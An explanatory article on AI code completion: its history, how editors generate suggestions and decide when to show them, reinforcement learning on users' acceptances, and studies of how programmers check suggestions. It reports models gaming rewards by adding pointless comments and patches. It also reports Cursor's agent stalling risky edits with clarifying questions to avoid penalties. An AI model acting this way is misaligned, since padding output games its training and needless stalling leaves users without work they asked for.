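# Code autocomplete as a model for judging AI suggestions in programming

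## What is code completion, and why compare AI suggestions to it?

Code completion, or autocomplete, is an editor feature that proposes text to insert where the programmer is typing. The programmer accepts a proposal with one key, usually Tab, or ignores it and keeps typing. Aye (2020), in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, cites a study of the Eclipse editor in which programmers used completion up to several times a minute, as often as copy and paste. For most of its history, completion filled in one name at a time. Since about 2019, programmers have also used the same key to accept whole lines and blocks of code written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

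Many programmers feel that AI tools work like the older code completion, in that the tool types and the programmer decides. If that is right, an AI suggestion only saves keystrokes on text the programmer had already decided to write, and overseeing it takes almost no effort. If the tool is instead supplying the content, much depends on oversight, which means that the programmer reads what the tool proposes, can judge it, and rejects or corrects it when it is wrong. This takes real work, and people can skip it.

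### From the Tab key to the coding agent

Suppose a programmer is writing a small shop program in a file named `shop.py`. The finished code describes a shopping cart, which holds a list of prices and can work out their average:

```python
class Cart:
    def __init__(self):
        self.prices = []

    def average_price(self):
        return sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)
```

The oldest kind of code completion works at the command line, where people run programs by typing their names. The programmer types `python sh` and presses Tab, and the computer fills in `shop.py` if no other file there begins with those letters. *Origins and Development of TOPS-20* (Murphy, 1989) traces this design to a problem with a system built at Berkeley in the 1960s, which completed a command automatically once the letters typed so far fitted only one. After COP it added the Y of COPY, so a fast typist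 who also typed Y put a stray letter in the next part of the command. The designers of TENEX, a 1969 operating system that Murphy worked on, therefore made completion wait for a keypress. Murphy describes the keypress as asking the system to type the rest "if you know what I mean". If the letters fitted several names, the machine beeped and waited for more letters.

When the programmer types `self.`, the editor opens a menu that lists `average_price` and `prices`. It finds these names by static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. Microsoft added such a menu to a mainstream product in 1996 and called it IntelliSense. In VS Code, Microsoft's current free editor, the list shrinks as the programmer types more letters, and Tab or Enter inserts the selected name, according to the editor's *IntelliSense* guide.

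In a real project that menu can run to dozens of entries, so researchers began to rank them. According to Aye's short history, Bruch and colleagues proposed using machine learning for the ranking in 2009, after noticing that Eclipse gave too much prominence to the general-purpose methods that every Java object has. Hindle and colleagues then connected the problem to the statistical modelling of language. Microsoft's version, IntelliCode, first ranked methods with a simple Markov chain (roughly, a table of what tends to follow what) and later with a neural network, according to the company's *Upgrading from IntelliCode custom team completions models to deep learning* (2023). In the shop program, alphabetical order puts `average_price` first, but a good ranking would move `prices` above it, because a method that computes an average rarely calls itself.

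The next generation of tools introduced ghost text, a suggestion shown in grey that becomes real code only when the programmer accepts it. When the programmer types `def average_price(self):` and presses Enter, the whole last line of the example appears. A "suggestion" is any piece of code that a tool proposes and the programmer may accept, edit or ignore. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates this generation from Deep TabNine in July 2019 and GitHub Copilot in June 2021. It dates the first chat assistants from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These assistants write code in reply to a typed request and leave the programmer to copy or apply it.

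Ghost text continues the line being typed, while a next edit suggestion proposes a change to existing code, near the cursor or elsewhere. If the programmer renames `prices` to `items` in the first method, the editor offers the matching change in the last line. In an example from the guide to Copilot's inline suggestions in VS Code, the programmer changes a class called `Point` to `Point3D`. Copilot proposes adding a `z` variable to the class and, once the programmer accepts that, proposes adding `z` to the distance calculation. Pressing Tab once jumps to the proposed edit, and pressing it again accepts it.

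A coding agent asked to make the average of an empty cart zero and add a test will edit `shop.py`, write and run the test, and return a finished change. The change may arrive as a commit (a recorded set of code changes) or a pull request (a request to merge such changes into a project). *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) distinguishes the tools of 2021, which it calls "super-charged autocomplete", from agents, which search, edit and run code across a whole project and fix their own errors as they go. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the programmer's role as shifting from driver, when using completion, to reviewer, when using an agent.

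Today's editors offer these generations side by side, but their relative use is changing fast. At Cursor, a popular AI code editor, 2.5 times as many people used Tab completion as used agents in March 2025. About a year later, agent users outnumbered Tab users two to one, according to the company's own figures in InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026). The ratio doesn't show whether people use Tab less than before or only use agents more.

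### Names that exist and text that is likely

Because Tab accepts both, it is easy to miss how ghost text differs from the ranked menu. The menu lists names that program analysis has found to exist, while the ghost text is a likely continuation. Aye describes the trade-off between these approaches. The rules of a programming language can produce every valid suggestion but don't show which are likely, while a language model can predict what is likely but cannot, in general, guarantee that its output is valid.

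In the shop program, the model might well suggest `return self.prices.mean()`. The line looks plausible, but `prices` is an ordinary Python list, and lists have no `mean` method. That method belongs to another kind of object, common in scientific code, so the completion menu would not have listed `mean` here. Programmers call this a hallucination, which *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed".

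Recent models still routinely invent names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then looked up every software package named in the answers in the two public registries that host such packages. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions referred to a package that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. The rate for ghost text may be higher or lower, because the model completes code using the programmer's own file as context instead of answering a whole question.

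An editor can analyze generated code afterwards, and many do, but this catches only some of the bugs. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* applied two standard Python checkers, among other methods, to the output of six models and found that such tools detected up to 70% of the bugs. In the last line of the shop program, every name in `sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)` exists, so the line can pass a check on names, but it divides by zero and crashes when the cart is empty.

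Tools are better divided by whether they can invent a suggestion than by whether they contain AI. IntelliCode's neural ranking is AI by any ordinary use of the word, yet it only reorders candidates from static analysis, so it cannot invent one. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (2020), whose models went into IntelliCode, describes this move from generating code to ranking it. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed design for the JetBrains editors, which generates grey multi-word suggestions but shows them only if they are syntactically correct. A syntax check alone would still let `self.prices.mean()` through, even if `prices` has no `mean` method.

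The old menu wasn't perfectly reliable either. VS Code mixes in plain words that haven't been checked by code analysis, and in JavaScript the menu may omit real methods when a library ships without type information. A programmer can also pick a name that exists but is the wrong one. Still, where analysis works, the menu provides information that ghost text lacks. Aye cites a study in which Dart programmers often used completion as a quick check on their own code. If the name you expect doesn't appear, something is wrong further up the file, but you can learn much less from the appearance of ghost text.

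Commercial support for the older approach is also declining. In late 2025 Microsoft retired the IntelliCode extension for VS Code, which had more than 60 million downloads, and directed its users to Copilot, according to Heise's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot*.

### "Exactly what's in my mind"

The best case for treating all of this as autocomplete comes from a mailing list. In May 2025 contributors to KDE, a community that makes free desktop software, were arguing over whether to ban AI tools. Liu (2025), in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools*, asked whether a ban would cover Copilot's completions, which by Liu's guess typed about 70% of the contributor's code and commit messages. Liu accepted one only "when it types exactly what's in my mind", and saw no difference from the traditional completion in an editor or from a Chinese input method. (With an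 input method, the typist typically enters the sound of a word in Latin letters and picks the intended characters from a list.)

A week later, Liu (2025) gave two examples in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools (Christoph Cullmann)*. When Liu types an `if` branch, Copilot supplies the matching `else` branch, and when Liu types half of a long function call, it fills in the remaining arguments. With these completions, typing slowed Liu's thinking less.

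This argument is stronger than it may look because it answers the objection about invented names. If a programmer accepts only text that matches a line already in mind, it hardly matters that the model can't guarantee the text is valid. A programmer who was about to write `sum(...) / len(...)` will reject `mean()` however often the model proposes it. The file ends up the same as if the programmer had typed every character, so the programmer wrote it, just as a person writes a letter typed with an input method. The crash on an empty cart is then the programmer's own oversight.

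In *Policy on LLM code?*, a thread on the forum of the painting program Krita, one participant defended code completion because the programmer decides each time whether it is what they want. Another answered that completion is a problem only when it comes from a generative model rather than from static analysis. At KDE, Akseli (2025) was mostly relaxed in a reply to Liu, saying that the real nuisance was long bug reports written by bots and that code that worked without overcomplicating things was not much of an issue. Still, Akseli would ideally have liked a ban on ethical and ecological grounds. Open-source projects, which publish their code and take changes from outsiders, have since had to settle such questions in written rules.

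Liu's account describes only Liu's own habits, and the 70% is a guess. Usage figures fit it loosely. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports acceptance rates (suggestions accepted divided by suggestions shown) of about 30% for JetBrains' cloud completion and 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. So programmers pass over roughly seven suggestions in ten, which is what one would expect if they were waiting for a match, but also if they often kept typing without looking.

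### What the comparison takes for granted

Liu's rule works because you can check a suggestion by matching it against a line you already have in mind. Without such a line, you have to work out what the code does, which is closer to reviewing a colleague's work. The comparison with autocomplete therefore depends on some conditions, all of which can be tested.

First, the programmer must already know what to write. Even the classic completion menu does not always meet this condition, because programmers also use it to search for functions they don't know, as Aye notes. But in that case only a single name is unknown, and code analysis has confirmed that it is valid. The Copilot guide in VS Code goes further, suggesting, for instance, that programmers write a comment such as "use recursion" and let the tool produce the code. A programmer who does that knows what the code is for but hasn't yet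 thought of the code itself. Asking people what they had in mind is a weak test, because they have already seen the suggestion and may mistake it for their own idea. A better test is to give similar programmers the same task, some with suggestions and some without, and compare what they write. Retention, which is how much accepted text is still in the code after a set time, is a rougher measure.

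The suggestion must also be short enough to read at a glance, as an `else` branch often is. But the same guide says ghost text is sometimes the rest of a line and sometimes a whole new block, and a next edit suggestion can change several lines in a place where the programmer wasn't looking. Someone who accepts twenty lines after half a second has not read them, so researchers can compare a suggestion's length with its dwell time, the time between the suggestion appearing and the programmer's next action.

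Finally, a wrong suggestion must be easy to recognise. A wrong name from a menu is often easy to spot, either by eye or because it causes an error when the program is built. `self.prices.mean()` looks right to anyone who has forgotten what kind of object `prices` is, and nearly everyone would miss the division by zero until a customer opens an empty cart. VS Code's guide sensibly tells programmers to check the proposed functions, dependencies and behaviour before they accept, which is far more checking than anyone does when an editor finishes a variable name. Experimenters can plant errors in suggestions and count how many go unnoticed. They can also measure comprehension, meaning how well programmers can explain code, find faults in it and change it, and see whether it is lower for code they accepted than for code they wrote.

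## How does an editor produce a suggestion and decide whether to show it?

Liu accepted a suggestion only when it matched a line already in mind. An editor has no access to that line, so it has to predict the programmer's next change from the code, the recent edits and the cursor position. The prediction must arrive before the programmer types the change.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports that in JetBrains' editors, 31% of model calls lead to a suggestion on the screen and programmers accept 31% of those, so about one call in ten ends with an accepted suggestion. Companies therefore put a lot of work into deciding when not to show a suggestion.

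### From keystroke to grey text

Suppose the programmer in `shop.py` wants to rename `prices` to `items`, and starts by deleting `prices` in the line that creates the list and typing `it`. Every keystroke can trigger a request to the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the Tab model in the Cursor editor runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In VS Code the programmer can also ask for a suggestion with a command.

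The editor then assembles the context, which is the text it sends to the model. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) gives a full example for the model that now produces Copilot's inline suggestions. The context starts with snippets of code that the programmer recently viewed, followed by the current file with numbered lines, a record of recent edits and the line with the cursor. It ends with an instruction to continue the programmer's work, put edits near the cursor first, and return an empty answer if the model has no good edit to offer.

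In the shop program, the record of edits matters most. Judging from the file alone, an editor could take `self.it` for the start of a new variable, but the record includes the deletion of `prices`, which makes a rename much more likely.

To save time, Microsoft puts the cursor line near the end of the prompt. The cursor moves with nearly every keystroke, and this order lets the server reuse its earlier computation on the unchanged text above that line.

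The context is also incomplete. Copilot draws on the current and open files, so VS Code's guide advises programmers to keep related files open. The guide also warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code. If the programmer knows that carts are sometimes empty but has never written this down, the model can't take it into account.

When the response comes back, the editor compares the proposed code with the existing code and chooses how to display the difference. VS Code has seven ways to do this. Ghost text suits an insertion, while other changes may appear as a deletion, a replaced word or two versions side by side. The editor shows the start of a long completion as soon as it arrives and reveals the rest gradually. When Microsoft switched off this gradual display for some users, they accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, although the model was the same. Pressing Escape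 dismisses a suggestion, and a separate shortcut accepts only its next word.

### Learning to fill a gap

An ordinary language model predicts text using only what comes before it. That suits someone writing at the end of a file, but programmers often work in the middle of one. If a programmer is writing the body of `__init__` above an existing `average_price` method, the text above the cursor shows only that the class is a cart. The code below the cursor calls `sum` and `len` on `self.prices`, so the missing line is almost certainly `self.prices = []`.

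At OpenAI, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, taught models to use the text on both sides by rearranging the training data. They cut a document at two random points and moved the middle piece to the end:

```
prefix, middle, suffix   →   prefix, suffix, middle
```

Special markers show where each piece begins. The model still predicts from left to right, but when it reaches the middle, the text from both sides is already in its input. An editor can send the code before the cursor as the prefix and the code after it as the suffix. The model writes the middle and produces an end marker once its text joins the suffix.

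Bavarian and colleagues applied this to half of the training documents. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained on unaltered text. The new models predicted ordinary text just as well and filled gaps better. Teaching a finished model to fill gaps took a lot of extra computing, so the team recommended including this training from the start.

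The random cuts can fall between any two characters, even inside a word. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes using such cuts so that the model can also complete a half-typed word. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) instead uses the code's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, to choose the missing piece. *Green AI* (2026) treats filling in the middle as one of the two main kinds of code completion, and the one closer to how people edit code in a modern editor.

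According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), general chat models tend to repeat the code before the cursor, overwrite the code after it, or insert text in the wrong place, so GitHub trains a specialised model for completion.

Fill-in-the-middle training rewards a model for reproducing the code that was removed, whether or not that code worked. Every gap in the training data has an answer, so the data contains no examples of a programmer who would prefer no suggestion.

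### One model for three kinds of edit

GitHub launched next edit suggestions in February 2025, and a year later Microsoft extended them to places far from the cursor. By then Copilot relied on three models. The completion model could only add text at the cursor. A second model rewrote a small window, from two lines above the cursor to five below, and a third handled edits elsewhere in the file or in other files. The editor queried them in a fixed order, so one suggestion could take up to four calls.

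The old system always used the completion model first, even when a correction would have been better. In the Copilot report's example, a programmer whose file is about feeding fish to penguins starts a new class by typing `Fa`. A completion can't replace letters already typed, so the old system extends this to `FastingPenguin`. The unified model replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

To cover all three kinds of edit, Microsoft had the new model write patches. A patch gives a file and a line number, then the lines to delete, marked with a minus, and the lines to add, marked with a plus. For the renaming in the shop program, a response might look like this (the count starts at line 0):

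```
/shop.py:2
-        self.it = []
+        self.items = []
/shop.py:5
-        return sum(self.prices) / len(self.prices)
+        return sum(self.items) / len(self.items)
```

The editor shows the first patch and keeps the second in a cache, a temporary store. Once the programmer accepts the first, the second can appear without another call to the model. Microsoft calls this "tab-tab-tab" behaviour. The editor waits 200 milliseconds before showing the second patch, because a suggestion that appears too fast can interrupt typing. When Microsoft tested removing the wait, programmers did not accept significantly more suggestions, so it kept the wait.

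When an editor caches several edits in a row, the programmer can easily keep pressing Tab, but the model wrote the later edits before the programmer had responded to the first. If the first edit rests on a wrong guess about what the programmer is doing, the others probably do too. Microsoft aimed for an average of about 1.3 patches per response because models that produced more patches also produced more invalid ones.

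### Training a model to hold back

One of the principles behind the Copilot model is "Earn each intervention". A correct edit can still be unwanted at that moment, so "the best response is sometimes no edit". Microsoft built this principle into the training, which started with 17,454 worked examples. In 45% of them, the right answer was to suggest nothing.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each task in the first phase, the model wrote eight responses, and an automatic grader passed or failed each one. When the reference answer was to make no edit, any edit failed. Otherwise, another language model judged the response on criteria such as correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's recent edits. An edit needed a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 to pass, while staying silent needed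 only 0.5 from the judge that scored silence. Fixed rules also failed some responses outright, such as edits that stopped the code from compiling.

Microsoft adjusted the judge's instructions over 24 rounds to bring its verdicts closer to programmers' recorded responses to earlier suggestions, such as acceptances and dismissals.

When Microsoft tried a reward bonus for responses with several patches, models learned to add pointless patches, such as trivial comments, so the team dropped the bonus. GitHub's earlier completion model had similarly padded its suggestions with comments when the reward favoured length too strongly.

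Microsoft then ran A/B experiments, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of the product. It first merged the two next-edit models and kept the completion model separate, then merged all three. It also changed how the editor handled suggestions, including by suppressing repeated ones. In the new system, ghost text that the programmer had ignored could remain after the cursor moved and come back as a next edit suggestion, so the programmer had to deal with it twice.

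| Comparison | Dismissed per user | Accepted per user | Time to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models against the old three | +16.0%* | −2.6%* | −6.8% |
| Final single model against two models | +12.2%* | +2.9%* | −10.8% |
| Final model with editor changes against two models | −10.1%* | +4.4%* | −11.0% |
| Repeats hidden against repeats allowed, same model | −22.4% | −1.5%* | +4.3% |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the twelve measures in each experiment.

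The correction is needed because a team that checks twelve measures at the usual threshold of 0.05 will often find an apparent effect by chance. Dividing that threshold by twelve gives about 0.004. The 10.06% fall in dismissals with the final system had a p-value of 0.045, so it does not meet the stricter threshold, as Microsoft acknowledges. The gains in speed do meet it, as does the 22.40% fall from hiding suggestions that the programmer had already ignored. Both groups in that test had the same model.

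That makes the suppression rule the best-supported reason for fewer dismissals. The last two rows of the table both use the same group of users who had the complete system, so their estimates can be combined. Together they suggest that, without the rule, the final system would have had roughly 16% more dismissals than the one it replaced. Anyone who compares dismissals before and after a release could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the editor.

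Dismissals are also rare. In the final system, programmers explicitly dismissed only 1.7% of ghost text and 5.3% of other suggestions, and usually just carried on. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the heaviest internal users who had the new model. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference in quality and three thought it had improved.

### Predicting a rejection

Another approach leaves the model as it is and adds a small program that estimates whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. Copilot had one by 2022. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the program computed a score from 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the editor showed nothing. Outsiders found this by examining Copilot's code and could only guess that the score was the chance of acceptance.

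JetBrains uses two such programs, which *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* calls control models. A trigger model runs before the call to the language model and can prevent that call. It uses about 120 facts, such as the programmer's current typing speed. A filter model runs afterwards, when several hundred more facts are available, including some about the suggestion. Both models combine many small decision trees, which run fast enough to keep up with typing.

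In A/B tests with 157 to 278 users per language, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin. Over the same period, the share of all code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%. Those falls were not statistically significant, but JetBrains' tests on recorded data also suggested a decrease.

A filter can raise the share of suggestions that programmers accept while giving them less code. Suppose an editor shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. If a filter hides 40 of the 100, including four that the programmer would have accepted, the programmer accepts 26 of the remaining 60. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43%, but the number of accepted suggestions falls by 13%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the other 36 hidden suggestions would have bothered the programmer.

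JetBrains set the trigger model to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. The company attributes the gap to people typing differently when they get different suggestions, which creates new occasions for a suggestion. Tests on recorded data can't capture this effect because the recorded typing doesn't change in response to the model.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares accepted and rejected suggestions in 66,329 logged interactions (the body of the paper gives 66,239) from 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they or their colleagues on the project had accepted more in the previous week. They were also more likely to accept when suggestions came at longer intervals, when the project's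 files had less code before the cursor, and when they used older versions of the editor. The company attributed the difference between editor versions to its model having been trained on older code and fitting newer libraries less well.

None of the features that the team measured in the suggestion itself made a significant difference, including its length and its similarity to the code before it. The team's predictor therefore uses the history of the developer and the project, plus the editor version, and nothing about the text of the suggestion. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time. (Its headline accuracy of 97.3% is less impressive than it sounds. The reported figures imply that programmers rejected about 90% of the suggestions in that test set, so a program that always predicted rejection would have scored about 90%.)

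This seems to conflict with the idea that programmers compare each suggestion with a line in mind. If they judged suggestions by content, a program that ignored the content should be much worse at predicting which ones they accept. But someone who spends a week on repetitive code will get good suggestions all week and accept many of them, which the predictor would treat as a habit of accepting. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the logs don't show the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends. Length and similarity are crude substitutes for it, and all the data come from one company.

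### Training on the Tab key

Cursor did without a separate filter and trained its Tab model directly on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple reward, which gives the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

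The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show no suggestion below that point. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to further edits.

The method requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. At the time, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

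A reward of zero for doing nothing can also make a model hold back too often. Cursor later applied the same kind of training to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised Composer for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

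### Is a suggestion worth reading?

The 25% in Cursor's example looks arbitrary, but a simple calculation can produce such a threshold. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that reading a suggestion costs the programmer r seconds, that accepting it saves s seconds of typing, and that the chance of acceptance is p. The programmer pays the reading cost every time and gets the saving only on acceptance, so showing the suggestion pays when

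p × s > r

If an `else` branch takes 2 seconds to read and saves 8 seconds of typing, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Accepting it gains the programmer 6 seconds overall, and rejecting it loses 2. Cursor's example reward has the same three-to-one ratio, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of 0.25 for a rejected one, so it gives the same threshold. Copilot's old cutoff of 15% would fit a reading time of 1.2 seconds for the same saving.

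People differ in how fast they read and how much they mind an interruption, so no single threshold for showing suggestions suits everyone. In early 2026 Copilot added an "eagerness" setting that lets users choose between more frequent suggestions and more relevant ones, according to a copy of the release notes at CoCalc.

Reading time also depends on how carefully the programmer reads. If a twenty-line block saves 90 seconds of typing and the programmer spends 40 seconds checking it, the threshold for showing it is 44%. If the programmer glances at it for 2 seconds and presses Tab, the threshold drops to about 2%, so by this calculation an editor should show more suggestions to programmers who check them less.

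That conclusion is wrong because the formula counts every accepted suggestion as a success. Let q be the chance that an accepted suggestion contains a mistake, and c the seconds it takes to find and fix the mistake later. The condition becomes

p × (s − q × c) > r

Suppose one accepted suggestion in a hundred contains a bug that takes ten minutes to fix. That adds an average of 6 seconds per accepted suggestion, which cuts the saving from 8 seconds to 2. Reading the suggestion also takes 2 seconds, so even one that the programmer is certain to accept only breaks even.

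A system tuned to acceptance does not measure q × c. It records the keypress at once, and at Cursor that keypress may help train a new version of the model within two hours, but the division by zero in `average_price` might take weeks to crash the shop. Microsoft also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, but those counts would miss this bug. Microsoft's compiling rule would not block the line either.

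The keypress also doesn't show why the programmer accepted the suggestion. Someone who already had the line in mind and someone who thought it looked about right both press Tab, and both acceptances count as successes. Training on acceptance will therefore favour code that merely looks convincing as much as code that programmers were about to write anyway.

Tuning for acceptance seems to have kept suggestions short and simple. GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later concluded that this could favour large numbers of such suggestions, which most resemble old-fashioned autocomplete. It has since also optimised for the amount of suggested text that programmers keep. Microsoft went further with its unified model, using a grader that fails a completion if it omits code the programmer seems to need, such as the body of a function. After Microsoft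 added that grader and a set of longer examples, the average insertion in its tests grew from 38 characters to 59.

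## How do programmers work with suggestions?

Some programmers use Copilot the way Liu does, accepting a line they already have in mind, but the same people may use it differently a few minutes later. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, most of them academics, work on programming tasks with Copilot and explain what they were doing. The researchers describe two modes. In acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there sooner. In exploration, the programmer isn't sure how to proceed and uses Copilot to look for an approach.

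### Acceleration and exploration

Barke and colleagues illustrate the modes with two scenes based on their sessions. Axel, a confident Python programmer, has a file of rules such as `AB => C` and wants to split each rule at the arrow. As he writes the loop, Copilot supplies the call to `split`:

```python
for rule in rules:
    rule_parts = rule.split(" => ")
```

The suggestion is short and close to what he expected, so he accepts it within a fraction of a second.

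Emily knows Python but has never used matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. She describes the chart she wants in a comment, opens a panel with up to ten suggestions and reads the first three carefully. They all have a similar structure and use common functions such as `plt.hist`, which reassures her, so she copies part of the first one:

```python
# Plot the first digits of the Fibonacci
# sequence as a histogram
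plt.hist(fib_first_digits, bins=range(0, 10))
```

She then runs the code and looks at the chart.

Axel's scene fits the comparison with a typing aid. One participant described this mode almost in Liu's words: "I already have the line of code in mind." Emily's scene doesn't fit, because she has no line of her own to compare with the suggestion. The suggestion also wrongly groups the 8s and 9s together, because `range(0, 10)` puts the edges of the bars at the integers from 0 to 9, and matplotlib counts a value on the final edge in the last bar. Another suggestion in the same panel, with `bins=10, range=(0, 10)`, keeps them apart. Emily takes the similarity between the suggestions as a sign that she can trust them, but these two count the 8s and 9s differently.

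Participants mostly accelerated once they had broken a task into small steps they understood. Knowing the language well mattered less than knowing the method. One participant was not very comfortable with Python but still accelerated because he or she knew what the program had to do. Even Axel uses suggestions to avoid having to recall function names. Programmers who are accelerating can therefore still get a little content from the tool, much as they do from the old completion menu.

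In this mode, participants checked suggestions by their general shape, looking for function names they expected or a familiar structure such as a loop. One participant rejected a suggestion on sight because it used a loop instead of a function that calls itself. Participants also accepted slightly wrong suggestions if the fix was obvious. When Copilot suggested a call to `handshake()`, which didn't exist, one participant changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()` and carried on.

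Long suggestions worked badly here. One participant took four seconds to dismiss a 16-line block, and others felt compelled to read such blocks and lost their train of thought. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because of these distractions. But a suggestion could contain something useful that the programmer hadn't planned. When one participant was writing a chat program, Copilot added a check that two users were distinct, and the participant said they would probably have forgotten the check at first.

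When exploring, participants read code line by line, looked up documentation and kept much more text that was only roughly right. One accepted 40 lines as close enough to modify. Several took a long suggestion, deleted most of its content and kept the structure.

Participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating, but each exploration takes longer, so most suggestions were not necessarily exploratory. The researchers had also designed two of the four tasks around unfamiliar libraries, whereas in a task with simple, familiar logic, participants tended to accelerate. People who used the language professionally accelerated more than the others.

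### Accept now, check later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how programmers divided their time when coding with Copilot. They gave 21 people at a large organisation, from interns to senior engineers, a coding task of up to about 20 minutes. They split the recording of each session into short segments, starting a new one whenever a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one. Right after the task, each participant watched their recording and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities.

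Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all activities specific to Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and writing prompts, took 51.5%. Participants saw about 49 suggestions each in sessions that averaged 12 minutes. They therefore spent roughly three seconds checking per suggestion shown, so the fraction of a second Axel took was evidently not typical.

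Programmers might have spent some of this time checking even without Copilot, because they also reread code they have typed themselves. The study had no group without Copilot, so it can't show how much checking the tool added. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before the study.

The labels help show whether programmers look at the suggestions they pass over, which acceptance rates can't show. Participants accepted 80% of the suggestions that appeared while they were checking them, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. This suggests that programmers never seriously considered many of the suggestions they passed over. The labelling rules exaggerate the difference, though, because a participant who read a suggestion and then typed something else had to label the whole segment as writing. For the same reason, 22.4% probably understates the share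 of time spent checking.

Participants also accepted some suggestions before checking them properly, intending to do so afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues call this deferring thought and counted 61 cases, or roughly one accepted suggestion in six. Some people wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours, which are easier to read than grey text. Others needed to see the code that came next. In one example, Copilot writes a class line by line, and one of the lines calls `self.cost()`, a method that doesn't exist yet. The programmer can't judge that line until Copilot has suggested the method too.

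When participants deferred thought, they checked the code immediately after accepting it in 53% of cases and did something else first in the rest. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. The two groups of suggestions did not differ significantly in length.

Programmers who accept a suggestion unread break Liu's rule, but they may still read it afterward. Some participants pressed Tab to put the code in the file so that they could read it there. When participants deferred thought, they accepted the suggestion after an average of 3.3 seconds, but the total came to 15.2 seconds once the researchers included the checking that followed. An editor that measures only dwell time would therefore miss most of that reading. These times don't establish whether such checking catches mistakes.

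### Beginners and the slow accept

Beginners often have no particular line of code in mind. In *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (2023), Prather, Reeves and colleagues observed 19 students near the end of a first programming course. In April 2022, each student had 30 minutes to write part of Minesweeper with Copilot, which none had used before. The program had to read a grid of mines and count the mines next to each empty square.

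Students sometimes typed out a suggestion by hand, often character for character, instead of pressing Tab. Prather and colleagues call this a "slow accept" and think it may show that beginners are wary of adding large amounts of unfamiliar code to their files. One student did it near the end of the session, after accepting many other suggestions the usual way, so it wasn't only first-time caution.

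In a slow accept, the programmer types out the tool's suggestion instead of pressing Tab to insert it. This saves no keystrokes, and a log that counts presses of Tab will not record it as an acceptance. An observer can't always tell whether the programmer is copying the suggestion or typing a line they had already planned.

Thirteen of the 19 students accepted a suggestion and then deleted it unchanged. Many spent most of their time adapting generated code and wrote very little from scratch. Prather and colleagues call this slow accepting, deleting and adapting "shepherding", meaning that the student spends most of the time trying to get the tool to produce the code they think they need. The term sometimes refers only to slowly accepting one suggestion after another. A student who is shepherding still has a goal and is trying to reach it.

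A drifting student has lost that direction and responds to the previous suggestion instead of to the problem. They accept a suggestion, adapt it, delete it and move on to the next. Adapting a wrong suggestion can take them further from a working program. In the Minesweeper task, for example, they might accept a loop that reads the grid incorrectly, change the counting code to fit it, and then accept another suggestion to repair the count.

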